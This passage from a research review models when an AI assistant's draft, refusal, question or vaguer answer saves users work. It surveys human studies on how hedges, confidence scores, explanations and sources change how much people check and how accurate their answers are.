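for any q above q†. With no draft, the cost is the time the user needs to do the task alone, assuming for now that people make no errors in their own work. The table shows how likely a draft can be to be wrong before no draft would be better, with Lijo's κ of 5 minutes and c of 600. The middle column uses his 10-minute repair. In the last column, a user who finds an error has to do the whole task from the beginning.

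| Time to do the task alone | Decline above this chance of error, with a 10-minute repair | Decline above this chance of error, if the user must start over |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 10 minutes | 2% | 2% |
| 20 minutes | 13% | 11% |
| 30 minutes | 48% | 27% |
| 60 minutes | never | 57% |

On a 30-minute task, a draft is worth having if it is even slightly more likely to be right than wrong. On a 10-minute task, it has to be about 98% reliable, because checking it properly would take most of the time it was meant to save. In the points system, these thresholds correspond to penalties of about 1.1 and 44 respectively. The penalties differ only because the tasks differ in length, since the harm from an undetected error is the same in both cases.

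Neither a hallucination rate nor a net score can show which assistant leaves a user with less work, because that depends on how long each question would take the user to research, which no benchmark measures. Suppose someone has 1,000 questions as hard as those in AA-Omniscience and treats every answer from the same assistant as equally doubtful. Using Lijo's figures, Gemini 4 Carbon would leave less work than Claude Opus 5.5 if each question took between about 16 and 45 minutes to research. Above that range, the extra right answers from Opus would be worth the extra checking, and below it the user would do better to use neither assistant. If every error meant starting over, Carbon would keep its advantage for questions that took up to almost two hours.

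These thresholds are sensitive to the assumption that people make no errors in their own work. If 2% of the tasks people did alone contained an equally damaging mistake that nobody caught, each task would add an average of 12 minutes of later damage. A draft for the 10-minute task would then be worth having as long as its chance of being wrong was below about 18%.

An assistant that honestly says "I don't know" can still leave the user more work than necessary if it doesn't say where to look. Suppose it cannot answer but names the right document, which cuts a 30-minute task to 20 minutes. Declining is then better than giving a draft once the draft is more than 13% likely to be wrong, compared with 48% for a bare "I don't know".

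In the earlier example, a signal picked out 20 answers with a 42% chance of error. Checking and repairing them, and dealing with the errors that slip through, takes about 29 minutes per answer. If the assistant declined those questions and the user needed 20 minutes to research each one, the user would save about 175 minutes in all. If each took an hour, the user would spend more than ten extra hours.

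A stronger objection to declining is that the assistant could show a doubtful answer with a warning and let the user decide whether to use it. A user who sees a draft marked "42% likely to be wrong" can discard it and do the task alone, so showing it does almost no harm. Users also know, at least roughly, how long their own tasks take, which the assistant doesn't. If the number is accurate and the user acts on it sensibly, a marked answer is never much worse than a refusal and is sometimes far better. The case for declining therefore depends on how people behave when they see a doubtful answer.

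### How people work when the AI holds back

In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2022) studied systems that answer the cases they are confident about and hand the rest to a person. Using images from wildlife cameras, the researchers varied whether they told people that the AI had deferred a case to them and whether they showed people the AI's prediction. Telling people that the AI had deferred, without showing its prediction, significantly improved their accuracy.

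This is evidence that people cannot always disregard a doubtful answer. But someone judging a photograph already has all the evidence and needs only to look at it carefully, while someone whose assistant declines a factual question may have to find the evidence first. The improvement in accuracy also does not show whether people spent more or less time reaching their judgments.

Programmers can often type a line or two themselves instead of checking a code suggestion. On such a short task, a suggestion has to be very reliable to be worth reading. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, used records from 535 programmers working with GitHub Copilot, which proposes code as they type. They built a system that predicts whether a programmer will accept a suggestion and hides those with little chance of being accepted. In a test on past records, it could have hidden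 a significant fraction of the suggestions that programmers rejected.

Hiding a suggestion saves the programmer from reading it and, unlike a refusal, does not interrupt the work. But the saving is an estimate, because the test replayed old sessions and no programmer worked with the filter on. The filter also predicts whether a programmer will accept a suggestion, not whether it is correct, so it would likely let through faulty suggestions that look convincing. Programmers would have fewer suggestions to read, but the errors they are most likely to miss would remain. The researchers also found that rewarding a system for getting its suggestions accepted can lower their quality.

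The most useful experiment would give people the same tasks with either a doubtful draft or a refusal, time them until they finished, and count the remaining errors. Nobody appears to have done this with AI assistants. The benchmarks measure what models do, Bondi and colleagues' result concerns accuracy, and Mozannar and colleagues worked from records. The minutes in the tables above are therefore calculations that don't use measured checking times.

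### Asking a question first

An assistant that lacks a detail can ask for it. For the dog's owner, a question about the dog's weight is far better than a guess or a refusal. Suppose a draft based on a guess has a 40% chance of error, and the answer to one question would reduce that to 5%. Using Lijo's figures, the total time for the draft falls from about 28 minutes to 14, which far outweighs the minute spent replying.

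That calculation assumes the user keeps checking as carefully as the remaining risk warrants. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested what people do after answering such questions. Their 180 participants used an assistant for everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip to New York. Half received a recommendation straight away, while the others first answered two questions about their preferences. Each participant saw three recommendations, two of which broke a requirement stated in the task. In one, for example, the lock would arrive after two weeks, but the user needed it installed within one.

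People who had answered questions spent less time reading the recommendation than people who had answered none, 55.0 seconds on average compared with 80.7. They also spent less time on the page where they decided whether to accept it or ask for changes, 60.4 seconds compared with 81.0. They accepted more of the faulty recommendations unchanged, 52% compared with 39%, and more of the sound ones, 76% compared with 61%.

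Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable, because the recommendations now matched the preferences people had stated. But the errors were no less common and no harder to spot than before, so reading less carefully was a mistake. People accepted 60% of the faulty recommendations when the broken requirement concerned a part of the decision that a question had covered, where they had reason to feel that the assistant had listened, compared with 43% when it concerned another part. Those who had answered questions felt better understood and more satisfied, but their general trust in the assistant was no higher.

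People took about 46 seconds less, measured from when the recommendation appeared. Zheng and colleagues did not include the time people had already spent answering the questions, so the true saving was smaller and may have been nothing. The experiment also fixed the number of errors in advance. In real use, a good question should prevent some errors, and that benefit could outweigh the loss of attention. The study shows how people treat the answer that follows a question, but it does not show whether they end up with fewer mistakes.

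### Giving a vaguer answer

Instead of declining to answer, an assistant can make a doubtful claim less specific until it is likely to be true, using a method that Jiang, Liu and Van Durme describe in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*. For example, a model asked for the largest city in the United States might answer Los Angeles on some attempts and New York or Chicago on others. An ordinary assistant would pick one, perhaps adding "possibly", and a cautious one would decline. An assistant using this method might answer that it is a coastal city, which is true of New York, the largest by population.

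The method starts with the answer the model gives most often when asked the same question repeatedly, then adds the nearest alternatives step by step. A language model writes a claim that fits each wider set. The researchers then use questions with known answers to find how wide the set must be for the claims to be true as often as the user requires. In their tests, a 7-billion-parameter model made fewer factual errors than GPT-4o on a difficult set of questions by answering less specifically.

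Whether a vaguer answer saves work depends on how much precision the user needs. "In the 1920s" is enough for someone deciding which half of a century to search in an archive, but someone filling in a date of birth still has to find the exact date, though within a smaller range. Scores for factual accuracy treat both users alike, and they favour vagueness much as ordinary tests favour guessing, because a broad enough claim can hardly be wrong. Jiang and colleagues graded the claims but did not time readers, so their work does not show whether a vague true answer takes less effort to use than a precise doubtful one.

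## How people read a stated confidence

When an assistant shows a doubtful answer with a warning, the user has to decide from the warning how likely the answer is to be right. Developers can give the warning as a percentage, a label or a phrase, but users also infer confidence from features that weren't meant to signal it, such as the length of the answer.

### What people infer without a signal

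*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared models' confidence in their answers with people's confidence in the same answers. In the first experiment, 122 people in the US each read 40 questions with a model's answer and its usual explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. Participants never saw the models' own confidence, which the researchers calculated from token probabilities.

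The *calibration gap* is the difference between the calibration error (ECE) of people's estimates and that of the model's confidence. The *discrimination gap* is the same difference for AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The last column of the table comes from a second experiment, in which the answer's wording matched the model's confidence.

| | Model's own confidence | People, usual explanation | People, matched wording |
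|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5: calibration error | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| GPT-3.5: AUROC | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM 2: calibration error | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| PaLM 2: AUROC | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o mini: calibration error | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
| GPT-4o mini: AUROC | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

When people read the models' usual explanations, they were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models' own confidence was a much better guide, but the explanations did not reflect it. People who thought they knew a subject well were not detectably better at judging the answers in the experiment.

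People also overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. The choice of questions may explain part of this. The researchers picked questions so that high and low model confidence were about equally common, and as a result GPT-4o mini answered only 63% correctly, compared with 85% on a larger sample of trivia. People used to a more reliable assistant would have expected it to get more of these questions right.

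Refusals are another possible clue, because if an assistant declines the questions it is likely to get wrong, its remaining answers are more reliable and users could check them less. But in the experiment in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), people did not think an assistant that sometimes refused was any more confident when it did answer. The researchers asked how confident the AI seemed, which is not quite the same as how likely it was to be right. Still, users who miss this clue may check the remaining answers as carefully as before, and abstention would save less work than it could.

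### Matching the words to the model's confidence

In their second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues told the models to open their answers with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", regardless of their real confidence. Another 179 people estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. For all three models, their estimates rose with each step up in wording, so people understand the order of such phrases.

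The researchers then kept only the ratings in which the phrase matched the model's confidence. For GPT-3.5, "not sure" counted as a match when the model's confidence was 65% or lower, and "sure" when it was above 75%. Both gaps narrowed, as the table shows. For GPT-4o mini, people's calibration error fell below the model's because the model was somewhat underconfident.

This was a simulation, since nobody in the experiment used an assistant whose phrases were reliable. The researchers also chose the cut-offs that gave the best results on the same ratings. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, the AUROC for GPT-3.5 was 0.649 and the calibration error was 0.203, so a little over half of the improvement did not depend on choosing the best cut-offs. A real system might do better than the simulation, because users could learn from experience that its phrases were reliable.

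Matched wording gave participants a better idea of which answers to doubt, but it did not make their own answers more accurate. After rating each of the model's multiple-choice answers, they gave their own, and in 82% of cases they chose the same option as the model. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. They did not know enough to correct the answers they doubted. They were asked to work from their own knowledge and the model's explanation, so the results do not show what they would have done with a search engine.

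### Longer answers seem more reliable

The second experiment also varied the length of the explanations. For GPT-3.5, the long ones had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while a third kind had only the answer and the phrase, about nine words. People had more confidence in longer explanations, but the extra words did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the phrase alone. The extra words also could not make the answers more accurate, because the model had chosen its answer before it wrote the explanation.

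An assistant that says it is unsure and then explains why in a hundred words may therefore leave the reader more confident than one that says only "I am not sure."

In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) varied the detail and tone of AI responses separately. Their 304 participants rated how likely a claim was to be true, or how far they agreed with an opinion, before and after reading one. Some responses gave one fact and one source, while others gave several of each, with statistics. The tone was hedged, neutral or emphatic. Detailed responses in a neutral tone changed beliefs the most. Emphatic responses also moved people towards the AI's position but were less likely to make them switch sides.

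Because the AI was always right about the factual claims, its influence raised people's accuracy on them from 63% to 80%. The experiment cannot show how often the same detail would have persuaded people of something false. In 19% of all responses, people moved away from the AI's position, often because they had misunderstood which side it was on. This happened more when the AI sounded unsure, so hedging can make an answer harder to understand.

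Explanations caused a similar problem in two newer experiments. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), seeing an AI's prediction raised people's accuracy from 37% to 50%. Adding an explanation raised their confidence but not their accuracy. The researchers had told them that the AI was right about 76% of the time. If that held for these questions, people would have done far better by accepting every prediction. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations made people follow the AI more often, mostly when it was wrong.

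### What "85% confident" means to a reader

Users and developers may interpret even a prominent number differently. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight AI users, aged 16 to 29, and showed them designs for displaying a chatbot's confidence in answers about a drug's side effects. All eight wanted to know how confident the chatbot was, but they disagreed about what its confidence meant, and several changed their interpretation during the interview. The table lists four interpretations of the same figure and the checks that would make sense for each.

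| What the reader takes "85% confident" to mean | What the reader would then check |
|---|---|
| The answer has an 85% chance of being right | The whole answer, for longer if an error would do more harm |
| 85% of the text is right | Every claim, until the wrong ones turn up |
| The answer is 85% faithful to its source | Whether the answer matches the source, and whether the source is any good |
| The assistant has already checked the answer | Little or nothing |

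Only the first reading fits the usual definition of calibration. Someone who takes the second reading will expect one or two errors in an answer with ten claims. If the figure is instead the chance that the whole answer is right, that person will usually search for errors that aren't there. The third reading leads people to compare the answer with its source, but an assistant can accurately repeat a web page that is wrong. A user who trusts the page may stop checking after confirming that the assistant copied the dose of labetalol correctly.

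The last reading is the most dangerous. One interviewee said of a very confident answer, "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that". With the figures from Lijo's example, an answer with a 15% chance of error is worth checking for about 14 minutes. A user who skips that check loses about 69 minutes on average, after counting both the time saved and the damage from missed errors.

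A sample of eight young people is too small to show how common each reading is, but the interviews do show that a perfectly calibrated number can fail because the user misunderstands what it measures. The interviewees wanted to know how the chatbot arrived at its figure, and Warren and colleagues suggest that developers explain this. One of their designs presented the rating as a measure of the quality of the sources, which is different from the chance that the answer is right.

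### How far one signal moves an opinion

Warren and colleagues showed each of 5,151 US adults one screenshot of a chatbot conversation. The question was about the snake plant, the dose of labetalol or the acceleration of a block, and the answer was either right or wrong. One group saw no indicator. Each of the other groups saw either a high or low confidence label, the same label in a more prominent bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), source icons, or source icons with a sentence that sounded sure or unsure. Participants rated the answer, learned whether it was right, and then rated the chatbot again.

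Among the roughly 4,100 people who saw a confidence signal, those shown high confidence rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5 on average, and those shown low confidence rated it at 3.62, a difference of only about a sixth of a standard deviation. Because this compares high with low confidence, adding a signal where there was none could have an even smaller effect. Ratings often did not differ from those of the group that saw no signal. Percentages had no detectably larger effect than labels, although someone who took them literally would have thought an 85% answer almost three times as likely to be right as a 30% one.

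Participants also responded weakly to low confidence when the stakes were high. They were more sceptical of the medical answer than of the other two, but a high or low signal did not affect their accuracy ratings detectably more for that answer than for the others. In the survey, people had named health as the subject where a warning mattered most.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports another small effect. On a seven-point scale, people were about a quarter of a point more confident in their own decisions when the AI's certainty was high than when it was low.

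The phrases in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment had a much clearer effect, probably because each person saw all three levels over 40 questions and could compare them, which a reader who sees a single label can't do. Regular users of an assistant see many confidence signals, like Steyvers's participants, but nobody asks them to estimate the chance that each answer is right, so they may pay the signals less attention.

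Warren's participants trusted the chatbot slightly more with a confidence label or source icons than with a percentage, but these differences disappeared once they learned whether the answer was right. Trust rose by 0.45 points on a five-point scale if the answer was right and fell by 1.42 if it was wrong. It fell furthest when the chatbot had signaled high confidence in a wrong answer. Part of that larger fall may reflect a higher starting point, because a high-confidence signal generally raised people's initial opinion of the chatbot.

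Warren and colleagues conclude that cautious signals may be safer than bold ones. The search model also supports caution, because underestimating the error rate is worse than overestimating it. Outside an experiment, though, users often never learn that an answer was wrong, so a confident error may not reduce their trust.

### Numbers, labels and phrases

People attach very different probabilities to phrases such as "likely". Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, asked 94 people to put numbers on 14 phrases in sentences such as "Sonia believes it is unlikely it will rain today". As a group, they ranked the phrases consistently, but individual answers varied much more.

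*Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 studies of how the public understands such words. "Likely" meant 72% on average, though study averages ranged from 66% to 94%. "Very likely" averaged 84%, with individual readings from 20% to 100%. People usually disagree less than those extremes suggest. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) asked 924 people about phrases in intelligence reports, and the standard deviation of their readings was 13 percentage points for "likely" and 21 for "unlikely". An assistant may therefore do better to call an answer "likely to be right" than "unlikely to be wrong".

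Small differences in how people read a phrase matter much more near the top of the scale than in the middle. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* gives the example of one person who takes "likely" to mean at least 50% and another who takes it to mean at least 75%. With Lijo's costs, an answer with a 50% chance of being right is worth about 20 minutes of checking and one with a 75% chance about 17, so the disagreement hardly affects the work. But an answer with an 84% chance, the average reading of "very likely", is worth nearly 15 minutes, while one with a 99% chance is worth less than a minute.

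If an assistant said "very likely" when it meant 99%, an average reader would waste about 14 minutes on each answer. Stronger phrases may not solve this, because Wintle's participants also gave "almost certainly" a lower probability than the official scale for intelligence reports does. Phrases can help users decide which answers to check first, but they are too vague for deciding which answers to leave unchecked when errors have serious consequences.

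People's understanding of a probability phrase is closer to its official meaning when the numerical range appears beside it. Wintle and colleagues measured how much each person's range for a phrase overlapped with the official range. The overlap averaged 32% when people saw only the phrase and 66% when the range followed it in brackets, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)". It was only 39% when people had a link to a table of definitions, and 40% when they could point at the phrase to see a note. Fewer than half of the people with either aid used it even once. The labels in Warren and colleagues' experiment came with a "Learn more" link, and a definition behind such a link would probably reach only a minority of users.

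Most people say they want numbers. In 10 of the 12 groups that Andreadis and colleagues reviewed, a majority preferred numbers, alone or with words, and most of Warren's interviewees preferred percentages to labels. Participants in the experiment trusted percentages slightly less than labels, but that isn't necessarily a reason to prefer labels, because "high confidence" may sound better than 85% even when 85% is more accurate.

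Models' abilities give little reason to choose between words and numbers for stating confidence. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) trained models to express their confidence in words or as a number, and the numbers matched the models' underlying confidence only slightly better. It also suggests that a model with a numerical score could choose its phrases to fit how a particular user reads them.

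Another AI system may also change how confident a statement sounds before a person reads it, for example by summarizing it. Belem and colleagues found that seven of ten models put numbers on uncertainty phrases much as people do, but whether the statement was true affected the models' numbers more than people's. When the researchers asked ChatGPT in June 2024 for headlines about two findings that scientists called "probable", it wrote that scientists "conclude" human activity drives climate change, but that a study "suggests" a "possible" link between vaccines and autism. The headlines were closer to the truth than the wording ChatGPT was given, but they no longer reported how sure the scientists in the source text were.

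### From belief to behaviour

Biswas and Lin separate trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a choice. Steyvers and colleagues measured what people believed about an answer and which option they chose, while Warren and colleagues measured opinions of a screenshot. Neither group recorded whether participants looked anything up, so their results cannot show whether a confidence signal reduces or prompts checking.

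A small change in belief may have no effect on checking. Most of Yazan and colleagues' participants consulted other sources either on every question or on none, and only a strong signal would change such fixed habits. Even a user who followed the search model would check for only two more minutes if a warning raised the apparent chance of error from 20% to 30%.

People's attitudes can also change without a matching change in behavior. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that links each claim in an AI answer about research papers to its evidence. The 26 participants reported less trust in the AI than when they used an ordinary interface, but they relied on its answers about as much. With so few people, the experiment could have missed a modest change in reliance, and several participants had little time to edit the answers. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), a larger experiment, found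 that one way of displaying uncertainty made people less confident in their final answers but also less likely to open links or search the web, perhaps because they relied on the display instead.

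## Whether people check less when the assistant is sure

Warren and colleagues' interviewees said they would use a confidence rating to decide whether to look for more information themselves. If people do check confident answers less, they may be skipping checks that would have found nothing, which saves time. They may be spending that time on doubtful answers instead, so that the total stays the same but they find more errors. Or they may be skipping checks that would have caught a mistake. To tell these possibilities apart, an experiment has to record how much people check each answer, how long they take overall and how many of their final answers are right.

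Many users already do little checking. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) reports a user study of several chat assistants in which people pointed at or clicked on the references for fewer than a quarter of answers on every platform. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for pointing and 12% for clicking. For users like these, a signal of how sure the assistant is can add work by prompting a check, but it can hardly remove any.

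### Hedges on half of the answers

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, gave 404 people in the US eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. One group had no AI. The other three saw answers from Microsoft's Copilot, with links to sources, and four of the eight answers were wrong. One of these three groups saw only answers without hedges. For the other two, half the answers opened with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems…") or in an impersonal form ("There is uncertainty, but it seems…"). The researchers placed the hedges at random, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than the others. People could use any source, and after each question they reported what they had based their answer on.

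| | No hedges | First-person group: plain answers | First-person group: hedged answers | Impersonal group: plain answers | Impersonal group: hedged answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported searching the web | 19.1% | 23.0% | 34.1% | 19.2% | 26.9% |
| Minutes per question | 2.13 | 2.00 | 2.19 | 1.84 | 2.23 |
| Final answer right | 63.9% | 73.6% | 75.7% | 69.4% | 70.3% |

People treated hedged answers differently. The first-person hedge raised reported web searching from 23.0% to 34.1%, and the impersonal hedge raised the time spent from 1.84 to 2.23 minutes. Both differences were statistically significant. Time spent was also higher with the first-person hedge, and searching was also higher with the impersonal one, but those differences could be due to chance.

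Averaged over all eight questions, however, neither group that saw hedges differed detectably from the group that saw none in its use of sources or the time it took. The average time was 2.13 minutes without hedges, 2.10 with first-person hedges and 2.03 with impersonal ones.

These results are compatible because a gap in checking between hedged and plain answers doesn't show whether people check hedged answers more, plain answers less, or both. Someone who used to search for 20% of answers might now search for 26% of the hedged ones and 14% of the plain ones, which is the same amount of work if half the answers are hedged. Or they might search for 32% of the hedged ones and still 20% of the plain ones, which is more work. The gap is 12 points in both cases, so telling them apart requires a comparison with people who saw no hedges.

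The results of that comparison are mixed. People who saw impersonal hedges seem to have shifted some of their time from plain answers to hedged ones, since they spent less time on plain answers than the group without hedges and slightly more on hedged ones. People who saw first-person hedges seem to have added searches, since they searched at least as often for plain answers as the group without hedges. Their average search rate over all questions was 27.0%, against 19.1% without hedges. The difference was not significant, but the estimates are too imprecise to show that total searching stayed the same, and there is no sign that it fell.

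First-person hedges such as "I'm not sure" raised people's accuracy from 63.9% to 72.8%. Nearly all of the gain came from questions the AI had answered wrongly, on which accuracy rose from 33.0% to 47.8%. Seeing hedges on half of the answers may have made people warier of all the answers. They were about as accurate on plain answers as on hedged ones, and more accurate on both than the group without hedges. Moving checks from plain answers to hedged ones can't explain the gain, because both kinds were equally likely to be wrong. People who saw the hedges were also less willing to use the system again, rating their intention at 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 in the group without hedges.

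Impersonal hedges raised average accuracy to 67.9%, though the increase could be due to chance. When the AI was right, people got 94.8% of questions right if its answer was plain and 83.1% if it was hedged, because the hedge led some of them to reject a correct answer.

Having an AI answer at all had a much larger effect on checking. People without AI reported searching the web for 92.9% of questions, while those who saw only plain answers did so for 19.1%. Even a first-person hedge closed only a small part of that gap. The people without AI were right 74.2% of the time, slightly more often than any group with it, and took only 1.57 minutes per question. This comparison puts the AI at a disadvantage, because it was wrong half the time and the people who used it also had to read and rate its answers.

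The figures for searching are self-reported, and people can overstate how much they search. For links, Kim and colleagues could compare self-reports with logged clicks. People said they had used their own reading of the linked sources for 64% to 72% of answers, but they had opened a link for only 31% to 35%. Some had apparently read only the titles.

### Scores for an answer, its steps or its words

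*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* avoids that problem by logging both link clicks and web searches. Its 192 participants answered eight hard medical questions with help from GPT-4o mini, which was again right on four of them. One group saw no uncertainty scores. The second saw a single score for the whole answer, shown as a red bar. The third saw a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, with a score for each. The fourth saw a score for each word, shown as a red background that was darker where the model was less certain.

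Only the step-by-step diagram detectably reduced checking. With it, people opened links for 31.8% of answers, compared with 55.7% without scores, and searched the web for 24.7% instead of 34.2%. Their accuracy was 64.6% with the diagram and 65.7% without scores. Neither accuracy nor time differed significantly.

The searches that people skipped seem to have been mostly ones they did not need. With the diagram, people searched for 33.9% of the wrong answers but only 15.7% of the right ones. Without scores, they searched for close to 33.9% of all answers, with no detectable difference between right and wrong ones. The diagram therefore seems to have reduced the number of checks, but people took about as long as they did without scores, perhaps because they spent the extra time studying the diagram. The experiment, with 48 people in each group, is also too small to show that skipping checks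 did no harm, because it could easily have missed a fall in accuracy of six percentage points.

People may have checked less because the diagram set out the arguments on each side, rather than because it showed scores. One participant did not verify because the tool seemed to "summarize all key information". Testing the same diagram without scores would separate the two effects.

The single score for the whole answer is the closest of the three to what a chat assistant might display. It did not detectably change how often people opened links or searched. Some people did use it as intended, including one who reported having to "really dig" when the score was around 50%. People who saw this score also reported searching the web more often when the AI was wrong (51.2%) than when it was right (39.7%).

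Scores for each word raised people's agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%. Agreement rose by about six points both when the AI was right and when it was wrong, so the scores seem to have reassured people without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. Accuracy did not improve. People accepted or rejected these short answers as a whole, and marks on words may be more useful for directing attention within a long text.

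People in this experiment checked far more than ordinary chat users seem to. The researchers recruited mostly graduates and put the links and a search panel beside each question, and many participants already expected the AI to make mistakes. There was therefore more checking for a signal to reduce, so the size of the reduction may not carry over to everyday use.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

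An answer can seem sure or doubtful without any confidence statement. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested three features that people use as clues: explanations, sources, and contradictions within an explanation. The 308 participants each answered eight difficult factual questions with help from a fictional assistant that was right half the time. The researchers asked them not to search the web, so opening the assistant's sources was the main way to check its answers.

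| | Answer alone | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers people accepted | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Wrong answers for which people opened a source | – | – | 27.9% | 22.1% |
| Minutes when Theta was right | 1.05 | 1.08 | 1.24 | 1.30 |
| Minutes when Theta was wrong | 0.89 | 1.05 | 1.39 | 1.44 |

Explanations made people accept more answers, right or wrong. People also opened sources slightly less often when there was an explanation, although that difference could be due to chance. Sources made people accept fewer wrong answers and more right ones. When there was no explanation, sources added about 11 seconds to the time people spent on a right answer and 30 seconds to the time they spent on a wrong one. The extra time went mainly to wrong answers, where checking was most needed, probably because people had to sort out why a source disagreed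 with Theta. The sources were real and mostly accurate, but an actual assistant's sources may not be.

Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, the assistant claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it was consistent, but they did not open detectably more sources or take detectably longer when there was a contradiction.

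Doubting a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question is often enough to correct it, because anyone who rejects a wrong "yes" has the right answer. Participants in both medical experiments could use this shortcut, which may be why first-person hedges raised accuracy without a detectable increase in total time. But doubting a wrong drug dose doesn't supply the correct one, so outside such experiments a warning would have to lead to more work to improve the result.

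Checking was slow and unreliable. When people opened a source, they spent 2.11 minutes on the question and were right 60.1% of the time, compared with 1.08 minutes and 49.2% when they didn't. If opening the source caused the whole improvement, each additional right answer took more than nine minutes of extra work. Careful people may have been more likely both to open sources and to answer correctly, so the actual time could be longer. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source still gave the wrong answer 63% of the time. Skipping such a check lets through fewer additional errors than the search model would predict, because the check would often have failed to catch the error.

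Checking habits also varied widely. Of the 308 people, 189 never opened a source and 45 (15%) opened one every time they could. By comparison, 38% of Ryser and colleagues' respondents said they always verify, although the two groups faced different tasks.

### Why poor signals make a limited test

The 2024 experiment placed hedges at random, so they contained no information about which answers were wrong. The random placement makes it clear that the wording caused the change in behaviour, but it also means that someone who checked only the hedged answers would find no more errors per check than someone who picked answers at random.

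Because the hedges were uninformative, the experiment could not show whether people truly saved work by checking less. Half of the unhedged answers were wrong, so anyone who stopped checking them was taking a serious risk. If those answers had been right 99% of the time, skipping the check would have been sensible. An experiment like this can measure how strongly people respond to a warning, but whether that response saves work or lets errors through depends on how reliable the warning is.

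If the AI had hedged all four of its wrong answers and none of its right ones, people's overall accuracy would have been roughly 72%. On the same basis, accuracy was 61% for people who saw no hedges and 71% for people without AI, so even perfect hedges would only have brought people level with those who had no AI. This rough estimate assumes people would have reacted as they did in the first-person group, where they were right about 93% of the time when the AI was right and didn't hedge, and 52% of the time when it was wrong and hedged. The gain is limited because people still ended up with the wrong answer nearly half the time after a warning.

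People would probably give more weight to a hedge that had proved reliable, but these participants had little chance to learn how far to trust one. They had only eight questions, and they learned from the debriefing at the end only that some of the AI's answers might have been inaccurate. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* had a similar weakness. It deliberately used uncalibrated scores, to resemble what current systems might display, and some participants noticed that the scores did not always match the quality of the answers. Participants may have reasonably decided to ignore the scores, which would partly explain their limited effect on checking.

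### A score that people knew was calibrated

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, gave people a much better signal. Participants judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true or false, with a link to a Google search beside each one. GPT-4o supplied a probability that each statement was true, which the researchers had calibrated using known answers. They explained the calibration to participants, tested whether they understood it, and showed them the correct answer after every statement. Participants earned 35 cents for each correct judgment, and giving accurate probability estimates improved their chance of winning another $20.

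In the main comparison, about 2,000 people judged some statements after seeing the score, and judged other statements knowing only that 65% of all the statements were true.

| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Reported using an outside source | 69.4% | 63.0% |
| Clicked the Google link | 41.8% | 37.2% |
| Seconds per statement | 48.3 | 44.6 |
| Judgments that were right | 68.9% | 72.3% |

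People did less work and made fewer mistakes. This is the clearest evidence that a calibrated signal can save effort, but the saving was small, at less than four seconds per statement, or about 8% of the time.

The time saved came almost entirely from statements with confident scores. People spent 7.0 seconds less on statements with a score above 0.75 and 4.4 seconds less on those below 0.25. On the statements in between, they spent 1.0 second less, which could be chance, and used outside sources slightly less often than they did without a score. They did not spend the time they saved on checking these statements more.

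A few of the checks people skipped would have been useful. Agarwal and colleagues estimated how often people would have been right using only their own evidence. When people could see the AI's score and made less effort, this rate fell by 2.7 percentage points for statements the score marked as probably false, but it barely changed over all statements. The estimate depends on assumptions about how people combine their own evidence with the AI's, but the rise in overall accuracy shows that the score more than made up for what people missed.

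In an earlier round of the experiment, all 1,501 participants saw the score for every statement. They spent about 40% less time on statements with a score of 1 than on those with a score of 0.5. This comparison between single answers greatly overstates the 8% saving, partly because only some statements have very confident scores. Statements that are easy for the AI also seem to be slightly easier for people, who would probably have spent less time on them anyway.

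### Checking that made the answer worse

People could have saved much more effort. When the score was below 0.33 or above 0.69, they would have been right more often if they had followed it. Instead they sometimes overruled it because they were too confident in their own evidence. In the earlier round, 16% of the statements they called certainly true were false, and 29% of those they called certainly false were true. This overconfidence was worst when they had not used an outside source, so trusting their own hunches was a bigger problem than checking too much. The researchers estimate that correcting people's overconfidence in their own information would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting their distrust of the AI would raise it by only 0.1.

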